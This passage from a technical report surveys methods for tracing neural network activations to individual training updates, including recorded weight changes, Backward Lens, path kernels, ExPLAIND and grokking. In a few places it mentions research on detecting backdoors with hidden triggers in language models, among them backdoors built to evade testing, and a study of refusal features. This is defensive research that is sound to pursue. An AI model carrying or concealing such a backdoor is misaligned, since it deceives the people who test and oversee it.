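The 9 percent accuracy is also far below the 25 percent that guessing among four outputs would give. While the network trains on clothes, every example pushes both digit outputs down, and because the hidden units are never negative, this lowers those outputs for digit images as well. The network may still have been able to tell a 0 from a 1 but answered "T-shirt" or "trousers" to both. If so, part of the recovery came from raising two suppressed outputs rather than retrieving anything specific about digits. Comparing only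 the two digit outputs before and after amplification would settle this. Gershman and colleagues plot only the accuracy on digits, so it is also unclear how much amplification reduces the network's accuracy on clothes.

### Sharper retrieval

If retrieval is the weak point, one could keep the whole list and search it better. With plain dot products, a stored input that matches half as well as another still gets half the weight, so thousands of weak matches can outweigh a few good ones. With a softmax, matches of 10 and 5 would get weights in a ratio of about 148 to 1. Irie and colleagues suggested using a softmax in 2022 but didn't try it, because the network would then have to use its full list during training.

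Schlegel, Nasser, Irie and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* that simply inserting a softmax doesn't work. A softmax divides by a total over all the keys, so each new key changes the output abruptly, even if its value is tiny. The old error signals are no longer the right values to store. The researchers solved this by giving each key-value pair its own adjustable weight and deriving a new rule for what to add at each step.

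Replacing the feed-forward blocks of a small image transformer with such layers raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one epoch from 48.4 to 54.4 percent. Separately, replacing the exponential in a trained network's softmax with a straight-line approximation sharply reduced accuracy, so the network depended on the sharper matching. The drawback is that the model grows with every training example. Schlegel and colleagues reduced this growth by adding a pair only when an input was far enough from all the stored keys, and otherwise adjusting the existing pairs by ordinary training.

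They contrast their layers with ordinary training, which they say involves "possibly irreversible compression". The claim that nothing is forgotten is literally true of the version that stores every pair. That version computes its output from the stored pairs every time, so splitting an output by training example needs no separate record.

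## Recorded updates and neurons in language models, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Robert Krzyzanowski recorded the weight changes of a small transformer language model throughout its training, then used the record to look for neurons that affect particular words. In 2024, Katz and colleagues translated single updates into words to see what each one writes into a layer. Neither project ranked updates by their contribution to an activation, but both are relevant to what we could learn about a language model from such a ranking.

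### A record of 882 gigabytes

Krzyzanowski did the experiment at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and describes it in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023). The motivation was that a finished model might contain a backdoor, a behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off. Some backdoors are built so that no efficient test of the finished model can find them, but a record of training might still show them forming.

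The model had three layers, 12.2 million parameters and a vocabulary of 28,000 tokens. It trained for five epochs on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, in passages of 35 tokens and mini-batches of 20 passages. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent, so every weight update came from the current batch.

The record took up 882 gigabytes even though it left out most of the model. Krzyzanowski excluded the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. With a vocabulary of 28,000 tokens and 200 numbers per token, those two matrices hold about 11 million parameters. The size of the record implies it covered about 750,000 weights, or about 6 percent of the model.

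Krzyzanowski first tried to match the changes at each step to the text in that step's mini-batch, but found no discernible relationship. Each mini-batch held 700 tokens from unrelated passages, so a large change in a weight could have come from any of them. Krzyzanowski then computed each passage's gradient separately, as Pfahler had done with images. This gave about 292,000 separate changes for each recorded weight over the whole run.

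### From large changes to words

At each step, Krzyzanowski kept only the 1,000 changes that were largest in absolute value. Each weight then had a list of the passages that had moved it most. The next task was to find what those passages had in common.

Ranking the words in the passages by frequency gave "the", "of" and commas, while ranking them by over-representation gave fragments such as "krist", which had appeared four times. It worked better to drop every word with fewer than 20 occurrences, take the 100 most over-represented of the rest, and keep the three most common of those. The words for one weight in the last layer included "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", which were six to ten times as frequent in its passages as in the training data overall.

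Krzyzanowski chose this rule after others had failed, so its output needed an independent check. Weights with large changes often shared a column of their matrix, and Krzyzanowski treated each column as a neuron. Krzyzanowski then set a neuron's weights to zero and checked which of the model's next-word predictions changed.

The clearest result involved a neuron in the last layer that passages containing "war" had changed sharply. In 232 cases, the model predicted "war" with the neuron, without it, or both, and removing the neuron changed the prediction in 130 of them (56 percent). Removing it also changed more than half of the relevant predictions for "song" and "road", which the rule had flagged, and for "film", which the rule had not.

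The name "war" neuron is a bit misleading, because in all five examples that Krzyzanowski prints, the model predicted "war" only after the neuron was removed. In those sentences, the neuron had been suppressing the word. The method couldn't have predicted this because it ignores the sign of each change.

Removing a neuron linked to sports words gave a weaker result, changing 18 of 130 predictions involving "season" (14 percent) and about the same share of those involving "league" and "game". For another neuron in the last layer, the rule had flagged 18 of the 28 words whose predictions changed.

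The rule failed in the first layer. Removing one neuron there affected predictions of 330 different words, but the rule had flagged only eight of them. The averages show the same problem.

| Matrix in the feed-forward block | Words affected by removing a neuron | Share of those words that the rule had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first matrix | 179 | 1.7% |
| Layer 1, second matrix | 261 | 2.3% |
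| Layer 3, first matrix | 192 | 3.5% |
| Layer 3, second matrix | 35 | 13.7% |

Twenty-three neurons, or 1.9 percent of those in the feed-forward blocks, had at least a partial link to specific words, and all of them were in the last layer. Neurons in early layers may compute general features that later layers use for many predictions, in which case no short list of words would describe them. Krzyzanowski found no way to connect changes in the attention heads to the text.

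Activations alone did not reveal the "war" neuron. Its average activation on "war" was not among the ten highest or lowest in its layer, and its values overlapped with those of its neighbours. Krzyzanowski takes this as evidence that the training record adds information, but I think the comparison uses too weak a baseline.

Activations show what a neuron responds to, while the test measured which predictions the neuron changes. Removing each of the 1,200 neurons in turn would have found any with a strong effect on "war", without needing a record of training. The post also gives no results for randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how unusual 56 percent is.

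### Large changes and large contributions

The experiment ranked changes by size rather than by their contribution to an activation, which also depends on the layer's input. If a weight changes by 0.02 but its input is zero for a given sentence, the contribution is zero. If 200 weights each change by 0.001 and their inputs are all 1, the contribution is 0.2. Krzyzanowski's method would favour the first case and probably miss the second. Krzyzanowski warns in the post that the method would miss a feature spread thinly over many neurons.

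The results therefore show which passages moved a neuron's weights a lot, but not which passages produced its response to a given sentence. Krzyzanowski could have determined the latter from the same record by applying each stored change to the finished model's input and scoring the results in the usual way.

Krzyzanowski estimated that a record of this kind for a model the size of GPT-3 would take 490 exabytes, and considered this affordable if it helped prevent deceptive models. In a follow-up project, *Scaling training process transparency*, Krzyzanowski reproduced the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences, but reported an engineering bottleneck well before reaching that scale. In 2024 the remaining money went to a study of models with planted triggers. Other researchers have since used influence functions to trace attention heads to training data.

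### Reading an update as words

*Backward Lens* won Katz and colleagues a best paper award at the 2024 EMNLP conference on language processing. It starts from the outer products in a single update. A text of n tokens gives each matrix n pairs of vectors, with an input x and an error signal e for each token. The researchers read these vectors as words with a method called the *logit lens*.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, the *residual stream*. After the last layer, an output matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from the middle of the model and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

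This projection works only for vectors the size of the residual stream. A feed-forward block has a first matrix that expands the vector, usually fourfold, and a second that shrinks it back. The input x has the right size for the first matrix, and the error signal e has the right size for the second. Reading these vectors also takes fewer projections than reading the gradient neuron by neuron. In GPT-2 medium, each matrix has 4,096 neurons and so needs 4,096 projections, while a six-token prompt has only six pairs of vectors.

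An error signal can resemble words because of how it starts out. Let dₖ be the output matrix's vector for token k, and pₖ the probability that the model gives that token. The signal passed back from the output matrix is

η × [(1 − p_target) d_target − the sum of pₖdₖ over all other tokens]

Suppose a model completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona", with probability 0.6, and a researcher trains it to answer "Paris", which has probability 0.01. The signal is then 0.99 of the "Paris" vector, minus 0.6 of the "Barcelona" vector and small amounts of other tokens' vectors, all multiplied by η. The residual stream carries this signal back to every layer, and other terms are added on the way. The derivation ignores layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers.

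### Imprint and shift

To see what the update does, apply the new matrix to the same input again:

(W + e xᵀ)x = Wx + ‖x‖² e

The output moves along the error signal by an amount that depends on the squared length of the input. Katz and colleagues call the effect on a feed-forward block "imprint and shift".

The *imprint* happens in the first matrix, where the update adds eⱼx to the incoming weights of each neuron j. When the layer receives x again, the neuron's pre-activation has changed by ‖x‖² eⱼ.

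The *shift* happens in the second matrix, whose inputs are the neurons' activations. The update adds xⱼe to the outgoing weights of a neuron with activation xⱼ. When the model sees the same input again, the neuron's activation multiplies this addition, giving xⱼ²e. Since a square is never negative, even a neuron with a negative activation pushes the output towards the target.

For any other input f, the update contributes (x·f)e to the output. With x = (1, 2) and e = (0.1, −0.1), the original input moves the output by (0.5, −0.5). The input (2, 0) moves it by (0.2, −0.2), and (2, −1) doesn't move it at all. *Backward Lens* therefore adds a label to each term in the split by update. The match x·f gives the strength of the contribution, and the words read from e describe its direction. In principle, one could search a training record for the updates that pushed a layer towards "Paris" on a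 particular sentence. But like the layer-wise decomposition, this account holds the layer's input fixed.

### Testing the account

Katz and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs factual prompts with false answers, and computed one plain gradient step for each.

The gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 percent of the time, except in the last layer's feed-forward block. There the rank was 1, because only the final token's vector can still affect the prediction.

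However, most of the outer products were tiny. In GPT-2 XL, the large error signals were at the subject of the sentence in early layers, and at the final token around the second quarter of the layers. This suggests that a training record could keep just a few pairs of vectors per text. But these edits trained the model on a single predicted token, and ordinary training corrects predictions at every position, so a record of it might need many more pairs.

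In nearly all layers, the target was among the words that the final token's error signal promoted most. The paper projects the gradient, which has the opposite sign, so its lists show the target at the bottom. For the Messi prompt, the signal in a middle layer of GPT-2 medium read as "Paris" and "Copenhagen", while the input written into the first matrix read as "team". An edit that changed the completion of "Pikachu is a type of" from "Pokémon" to "music" promoted "music" and suppressed "Pokémon". The readings were poor in the first few layers, where the logit lens also works badly on ordinary activations.

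The researchers then made an update without back-propagation. They ran the prompt once, took the final token's input x to the second matrix of one block, and added η d_target xᵀ to that matrix. If a back-propagated update mostly writes the target's vector, this one should behave similarly. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning of the same block and with ROME, a specialised method for editing facts, on 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL.

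| Method | Gives new answer to the edited prompt | Gives new answer to paraphrases | Correct on related prompts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% |
| Imitation update | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% |

The imitation came close to fine-tuning on all three measures, including the damage to related prompts. This is good evidence for the shift, although the researchers chose the block and learning rate that did best on this benchmark. The damage fits the algebra, since a related prompt has a similar input and so gets much of the same push. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that in such results, merely shifting the output can be mistaken for editing a fact.

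Applying this to a whole training run would take more care. Adam adds complications. The output matrix also changes during pretraining, so reading an early error signal with the final matrix could give the wrong words. A record would need to include the output matrix from the time of each update.

### Later uses and a limit on the readings

In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf (2024) extended the account to attention layers. They showed that the error signal for a token's query is a weighted sum of keys, and the error signal for a key is a weighted sum of queries. When they trained GPT-2 to complete "Cherry tomato is a type of" with "tomato", the update to one head moved the query of "of" and the key of "tomato" towards each other. This may help to explain why Krzyzanowski learned nothing about attention heads from word counts, since the heads' updates encode relations between tokens, which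 a list of frequent words can't capture.

The vocabulary readings are less reliable beyond the top few words. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured how much of the gradient is lost when it passes back through the output matrix, which has to compress tens of thousands of token scores into a few thousand numbers. Across five families of language models, the gradient lost 95 to 99 percent of its length. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the target token's entry kept its sign, and the next five to ten entries shrank but still resembled the originals. Much of what remained was noise spread over the rest of the vocabulary, so finding "Paris" at the top of a list is meaningful, but a word far down the list may not be.

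Other work studies larger amounts of training than a single edit. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) expresses the leading terms of a transformer's gradients using statistics of the training text, such as how often one token appears somewhere before another. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) summarises the whole weight change from fine-tuning in a page of words for a reviewer. For part of this summary, a script feeds a token's vector to the last feed-forward block from before and after fine-tuning, then lists the tokens most promoted by the difference between the two outputs. In one example, the token "test" led to "invalid". The script compares only the starting and final weights, so it can show that fine-tuning created this link but not which update or training example did.

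## Including changes in earlier layers: path decompositions, 2020 to 2026

The layer-wise decomposition holds a layer's input fixed, so it leaves out the changes training made to earlier layers. Path decompositions include those changes by measuring how much an activation or output changed at each training step, with all layers free to change.

### A network with two weights

In a simple example, a network multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then multiplies the result by a second weight, w₂. Both weights start at 1 and the input is 1, so the output starts at 1. Step 1 raises w₁ to 2, so the output rises to 2. Step 2 raises w₂ to 3, so the output rises to 6.

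The layer-wise split of the second layer fixes that layer's input at its final value, 2. The starting weight contributes 1 × 2 = 2, step 1 contributes nothing because it did not change w₂, and step 2 contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The path split instead gives the output's starting value, 1, and its increase at each step, 1 and then 4. The table also shows the results with the two steps in the opposite order.

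| Split | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ changes first: layer-wise | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| w₁ changes first: path | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| w₂ changes first: layer-wise | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| w₂ changes first: path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The layer-wise split counts the effect of changing w₁ as part of the starting weight's share, so that share is 2 even though the untrained network's output was 1. It also gives the change in w₂ a contribution of 4, whichever weight changes first. In the path split, the change in w₂ contributes 4 if w₂ changes second but 2 if it changes first, because w₁ is then still 1.

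A path split also works on the output of a nonlinear function. In the toy layer at the start of the report, the second output's pre-activation went from 1 to −0.5 to 1.5. Applying ReLU to its three contributions separately gave a total of 3 instead of 1.5. But the activation went from 1 to 0 to 1.5, so its path split is 1, −1 and 1.5, which sums to the correct 1.5.

We can find each training step's contribution without calculus by saving the weights after every step, running the input through each saved copy, and subtracting each result from the next. Attributing the change at a given step to particular weights or training examples is harder, because they all act at once.

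### Two ways for a pre-activation to change

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, divide the total change in a layer's pre-activation into two terms. Let f₀ be the layer's input before training and f its input afterwards. Then

Wf − W₀f₀ = (W − W₀)f + W₀(f − f₀)

The first term is the change in the layer's own weights, applied to its final input. The second is the change in the input, passed through the layer's starting weights. Haas and colleagues call these the *effective* and *propagating* updates. In the two-weight network, the output rose by 5, of which 2 × 2 = 4 is effective and 1 × 1 = 1 is propagating.

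The effective term equals the sum of the contributions Δₜf in the layer-wise decomposition. That decomposition counts the propagating term, W₀(f − f₀), as part of the starting weights' contribution, W₀f = W₀f₀ + W₀(f − f₀). A large contribution from the starting weights therefore doesn't show that the layer's response existed before training, because training may have changed the input that the layer receives from lower layers.

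The two-term split involves a choice, which is easier to see in the longer version given by Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. They multiply out the final weights and final input into four terms:

Wf = W₀f₀ + (W − W₀)f₀ + W₀(f − f₀) + (W − W₀)(f − f₀)

For the two-weight network, these terms are 1, 2, 1 and 2. The last term exists only because both layers changed. Haas and colleagues count it with the layer's weights, so they attribute 4 of the rise of 5 to the weights and 1 to the input. It could just as well be counted with the input, which would attribute 2 to the weights and 3 to the input.

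For a single training step, the same algebra gives

change in pre-activation at step t = Δₜfₜ + Wₜ₋₁(fₜ − fₜ₋₁)

where fₜ is the layer's input after step t. Adding this up over all steps gives the path split of the pre-activation. Each update now acts on the input of its own time, and the step also gets credit for what it did in the layers below.

### Why small updates can have large effects in wide layers

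Each number in a pre-activation is the dot product of one row of the weight matrix with the input. If both have n entries of size about 1, the dot product is typically about √n when their signs are unrelated, because most of the terms cancel, and about n when their signs match. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, these values are about 64 and 4,096.

Starting weights are random, so they give the smaller figure. A gradient update from one example gives the larger one for any input similar to that example, because every row of the update is a multiple of the example's input. At this width, an update with entries 64 times smaller than the starting weights can therefore contribute as much to the pre-activation as the starting weights do. In a layer four times as wide, the entries could be 128 times smaller. Training can barely change a matrix's entries and still change its outputs a lot, which is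 one more reason not to rank updates by the size of their weight changes.

This calculation is the basis of *maximal update parameterization*, or muP, a set of rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates of wide networks. With Adam, muP makes a hidden layer's learning rate inversely proportional to its width. The rules assume that updates stay aligned with the layer's inputs during training, and researchers disagree about how far that is true.

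Everett and colleagues measured how well each layer's full weight matrix aligned with the layer's input during language model training. On a scale where 0.5 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment, the feed-forward layers started at 0.5 and never rose above 0.8. Haas and colleagues object that the full matrix is the wrong thing to measure. In a wide layer, the starting weights are much larger than the updates, so they dominate the measurement even if the updates are perfectly aligned.

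They therefore measured the two terms of their split separately, in transformers of several widths trained with AdamW. Alignment between a layer's accumulated updates and its inputs fell during training, but by about the same amount at every width. If the alignment had disappeared, the measure would have fallen with the square root of the width. After about 2,000 batches, the results were much closer to no dependence on width than to that square-root relationship.

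They found the same for the propagating term at the last layer, where the changes in the input stayed aligned with the starting weights. This makes sense because back-propagation sends error signals to the lower layers through the last layer's weights, so the lower layers learn to move their outputs along directions those weights already respond to. In theory, this term grows with the square root of the width if the starting weights are standard and the lower layers keep learning. In a very wide network, training could therefore account for most of what the layer-wise split attributes to the last layer's starting weights.

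Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, reached a different conclusion about individual updates. They trained LLaMA-type language models and measured the ratio between how well each step's update aligned with the layer's inputs and how well the full weight matrix did. If an update is fully aligned and the weights are random, this ratio is about 45 in a layer with 2,048 inputs, so changing the weights by 1 percent changes the layer's output by about 45 percent. In their experiments, the ratio quickly fell to about 1 at every width they tried, and from then on a 1 percent change in the weights changed the output by only about 1 percent.

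Their explanation is batch size. When a layer trains on B inputs at once, its response to one of them is changed by that input's own outer product, which is perfectly aligned with it, and by the outer products of the other B − 1 inputs. If the examples are unrelated, each of the others has an effect about √n times smaller, where n is the layer's input dimension, but their random sum grows as √B. Together they outweigh the input's own effect by a factor of about √(B/n), or 23 for a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and an input dimension of 2,048. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens are strongly correlated, which keeps the alignment high, but this correlation fades.

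The two sets of measurements may not conflict. Haas and colleagues added up all the changes since the start of training and compared their effect with the largest effect a matrix of that strength could have on any input. Kosson and colleagues took single steps and compared each update's effect with its overall size. This measure drops when an update spreads over many directions, which is why Haas and colleagues avoided measures of this kind. The factor of 23 still matters for tracing activations to individual examples, because in large batches a token's own gradient may explain little of how the network's response to that token changed at that step.

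### Path kernels

The mathematics for dividing each step among weights and examples comes from a result about *kernel machines*. These are models that store training examples and predict by comparing a new input with each of them:

prediction = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

The *kernel* K measures how similar two inputs are, and the coefficients a determine how much each stored example counts. Domingos (2020) argues in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that trained neural networks have approximately this form.

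Suppose that the learning rate is so small that the weights w move along a smooth curve, always in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Let y(x) be the network's output for a new input x, and Lᵢ′ the derivative of the loss on training example i with respect to the output for that example. By the chain rule, the output for x changes at the rate

dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ)

where each ∇ is a gradient with respect to all the weights. Training on example i thus moves the output for x to the extent that the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

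y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) dt

where y₀ is the output of the untrained network. Domingos calls the integral of the dot product alone, without Lᵢ′, the *path kernel*. The coefficient aᵢ is then minus the average of Lᵢ′ along the path, weighted by the dot product at each moment. TracIn sums the same kind of dot product, but for the loss on a test example and at selected checkpoints. For a linear model, the path kernel reduces to the dot product of the two inputs, which is the attention weight in the dual form.

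As Domingos acknowledges, this isn't strictly an ordinary kernel machine, because the coefficients and the constant term depend on the new input x. The sum over examples is still correct, so this matters little for tracing an output to its training.

Domingos also concludes, more broadly, that the result casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations. On this view, a network relies on predefined features, like any other kernel machine, and these are the gradients of a function fixed in advance. I don't think this follows. The formula for the gradient is fixed in advance, but the gradient's value depends on the weights, which training changes. In the two-weight network, the gradient of the output with respect to w₂ is w₁. Step 1 doubled w₁, which is why step 2 raised the output by 4 instead of 2. The path kernel includes such changes in its integral, so it can't be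 evidence that they don't happen.

### Making the sum exact for real training steps

Real training updates weights in discrete steps. Suppose the two-weight network changes both weights in a single step, w₁ from 1 to 2 and w₂ from 1 to 3. Both gradients are 1 at the start of the step, so the predicted rise is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, but the actual rise is 5.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes this error by averaging the gradient of the output for the new input along the straight line from the old weights to the new, since that gradient changes as the weights move. The method holds the training gradient fixed because the optimiser computes it once, at the start of the step, and it sets the direction in which the weights move. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average gradient times the change in the weights is exactly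 the change in the output. In the example, w₂ averages 2 along the line and w₁ averages 1.5, so the output changes by 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.

In practice, a computer estimates the average from evenly spaced points on the line. For a small network that sorted artificial data into three classes, 100 points reproduced the outputs to within rounding error. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the predictions matched the network's when 200 points were used per step, but not with a single point, which is how earlier work had approximated the path kernel.

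Bell and colleagues need two further conditions to call the result a single kernel machine, though the sum itself requires neither. The untrained network must give the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output must also stay constant during training, which it does if one takes the logarithms of the class probabilities as the output.

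The straight line is a choice, as in Loss Change Allocation. Bell and colleagues point out that changing the weights one at a time would be equally valid and give the same final output. The step's total is 5 either way, so a split by training step doesn't depend on the path chosen within each step, but a finer split by weight or example does.

### The formula for AdamW

Bell and colleagues worked with plain gradient descent on the whole training set. ExPLAIND, by Eichin and colleagues, extends the sum to mini-batches, changing learning rates, momentum and AdamW. The derivation starts from a single step. Let θₛ be all the network's weights before step s, and Gₛ(x) the gradient of the output for x, averaged along the straight line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. As before,

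f(x) after the step − f(x) before it = Gₛ(x)·(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)

The rest of the derivation consists of writing out the change in the weights. AdamW makes the change

θₛ₊₁ − θₛ = −ηₛ m / (√v + ε) − ηₛλθₛ

Here ηₛ is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradients, v is a running average of their squares, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of weight decay.

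If β is the momentum setting and gᵢ the gradient at step i, numbering the steps from 0, then

m = Σ cₛᵢ gᵢ, with cₛᵢ = (1 − β)βˢ⁻ⁱ / (1 − βˢ⁺¹)

The sum runs over all steps up to s, and the denominator makes the coefficients add up to 1. A batch can influence many later updates. Eichin and colleagues trained one transformer with β = 0.98, so except in the first steps, a gradient has a weight of 0.02 in the step that computed it and half that weight 34 steps later.

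Each gᵢ is itself a weighted sum of the gradients of the examples in its batch. Collecting everything at step s that came from training example k gives

Tₛ(k) = ηₛ Σ cₛᵢ (k's part of gᵢ) / (√v + ε)

where the sum includes only the steps that used k. The divisor is still the one that AdamW computed from all the examples together.

Substituting these pieces and adding up all N steps gives the theorem:

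final f(x) = initial f(x) − Σₖ Σₛ Gₛ(x)·Tₛ(k) − Σₛ Gₛ(x)·(ηₛλθₛ)

The first double sum is the effect of the training data, and the last sum is the effect of weight decay. Every dot product is a sum over individual weights, so the smallest unit is the effect of one training example, through one weight, at one step, on one output. One can add these units in any combination, for example to find what all the cat pictures contributed through the third layer in the second epoch.

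Eichin and colleagues show that the same formula works when f is the loss, the gap between two logits, or the activations of any layer, instead of the network's final output. For activations, Gₛ(x) becomes the average gradient of those activations, while Tₛ(k) and the weight-decay term stay the same. Weights above the layer drop out of the formula because changing them doesn't affect the layer's activations. They still have an indirect effect because they helped determine the training gradients.

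This splits the whole activation vector and includes changes in the lower layers. The dot-product and cosine scores apply to it without modification. The dot-product scores of the steps and the initial activation add up to the squared length of the final activation, as they do in the layer-wise decomposition once the starting weights are included.

The proof assumes that the network's output is a smooth function of its weights, which isn't quite true of ReLU networks, because ReLU has a corner at zero. Eichin and colleagues assign a value to the gradient at the corner, as training software does.

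### How accurate the sum is

Eichin and colleagues tested the formula on a small transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113) and on two small image classifiers. The table shows how often the reconstructed output gave the same answer as the real network, for different numbers of points used to average the gradient at each step.

| Network and task | 10 points | 100 points |
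|---|---|---|
| Transformer, addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.8% | 100% |

The paper doesn't explain why the transformer needed more points. One likely reason is that small errors at each step had more time to accumulate. The transformer trained for 1,939 steps, while the MNIST network trained for only 20, making a single pass through 5,120 images in batches of 256.

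The match at 100 points confirms that the formula and the program are correct, but it can't show that the individual parts are meaningful, because any division of the correct total would pass the same test. For example, moving the weights one at a time within each step would also reproduce every answer but give the weights different scores.

The pruning test gives more direct evidence about the parts. Eichin and colleagues scored every weight of a convolutional network by its total influence on the outputs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer intact. They compared this with a popular pruning method that removes small weights and retrains the network after each round. With between 70 and 99 percent of the weights removed, the two methods reached similar accuracy, although pruning by influence involved no retraining. The output probabilities of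 the network pruned by influence also stayed much closer to those of the original network.

That is good evidence that the scores identify weights the network relies on. The closeness to the original is weaker evidence, since retraining can move the outputs of the other method's networks away from the original outputs. A fairer comparison would remove small weights without retraining. The test also covers only the split by weight, so it doesn't show whether the scores for training steps or examples are equally good.

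### What it costs

A complete record has one number for every combination of training step, weight, training example and output. The modular-addition transformer is tiny, with roughly 100,000 weights, 4,000 training examples and 115 outputs. Even so, its complete record for one input would contain nearly 10¹⁴ numbers, or more than 300 terabytes.

The program can add the numbers up as it goes, so it doesn't need to store them all. Computing them still took much longer than training. Eichin and colleagues trained and retrained their small models in less than five hours on part of one graphics processor, while a full run of the analysis took about 20 hours on a newer and larger one. Attributing the MNIST network's predictions to its training data took only 170 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for TracIn.

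If we don't need a separate score for each training example, we can save work by adding up the examples' gradients before taking the dot product with Gₛ(x). This gives exactly the same totals.

The other way is to leave out some of the training steps, which does lose information. To test this, Eichin and colleagues trained the MNIST network for five epochs and ranked the steps by how much each changed the loss on held-out images. Keeping the top 60 percent of steps still gave predictions close to the network's own. This is a fairly modest reduction in computation, and it doesn't reduce the number of checkpoints to save during training, because the ranking requires the weights from every step.

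### Simulating a single update

An alternative that takes less compute is to make one training update, see how the activations change, and undo it. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) did this in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Half of their 200 fine-tuning examples showed the model refusing a harmful request, and half showed it answering a harmless one. For each example, they simulated one gradient step and recorded the residual stream at layer 10 on a separate set of prompts, before and after the step.

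The difference already includes the effects of all the layers below, and it requires no integral or record of training. Habibi and colleagues chose this approach because working out the change analytically for every prompt would have taken too much computation.

They used the measurements to study what makes the model refuse. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, they found 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They used a simple linear model to predict from these features how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I can't", and estimated how each fine-tuning example would change the linear model's coefficients. Examples often had their largest effect on features unrelated to their purpose. Retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on the full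 set.

The linear model is the weakest part of the analysis. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for always guessing the more common answer. It beat that baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9 percent against 50. The interpretation of the measured changes in activation depends on this model, although the measurements themselves don't.

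A simulated update also differs from a path decomposition because it shows what the model would learn from an example now, not how updates to earlier versions of the model produced its current activation. An example that the model has fully learned would barely change it now, even if that example was crucial early in training. Simulating updates at a series of saved checkpoints gets closer to the training history. Eichin and colleagues did this for EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, simulating one update at each of 37 pretraining checkpoints.

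## What path decompositions showed about grokking and language-model pretraining

Eichin and colleagues used their path decomposition to split the outputs of a tiny transformer that learned addition and the loss of EuroLLM during pretraining. They did not split a hidden activation in either study, although the formula allows it. The addition study gives the stronger evidence because the network was small enough to retrain as a test.

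### Grokking and its three phases

In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then suddenly starts getting the new ones right after much more training. The standard example is addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the possible pairs of numbers and is tested on the rest.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs. Every step used all the training pairs, so each epoch was one step. The network soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 epochs to generalise.

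They then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents numbers as angles on a circle, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer c with a weighted sum of waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every wave peaks at the correct answer. The network used five frequencies k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One wave would not be enough, because at frequency 14 an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35 that answer scores −0.99, so adding the waves gives it a lower total than the correct answer.

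Because the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could track the general solution separately from the memorised one. They measured how well the network did with those frequencies removed from its outputs, and how well it did with everything else removed.

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, without help from the five frequencies |
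| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network relied more and more on the five frequencies for the training pairs, while test loss stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped |

A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Here the circuit for addition formed well before the network could use it on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the delay to the memorised solution, which remained in the weights until weight decay removed it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

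### Which layers changed the output

Eichin and colleagues trained a similar transformer on 4,000 of 6,328 pairs. Its embedding turns each token into a vector, an attention layer combines the vectors, two linear layers process the result, and an output layer, which they call the decoder, computes the scores. The network reached nearly perfect training accuracy around step 800, when test accuracy was still close to zero. It reached full test accuracy at step 1,939, when they stopped training.

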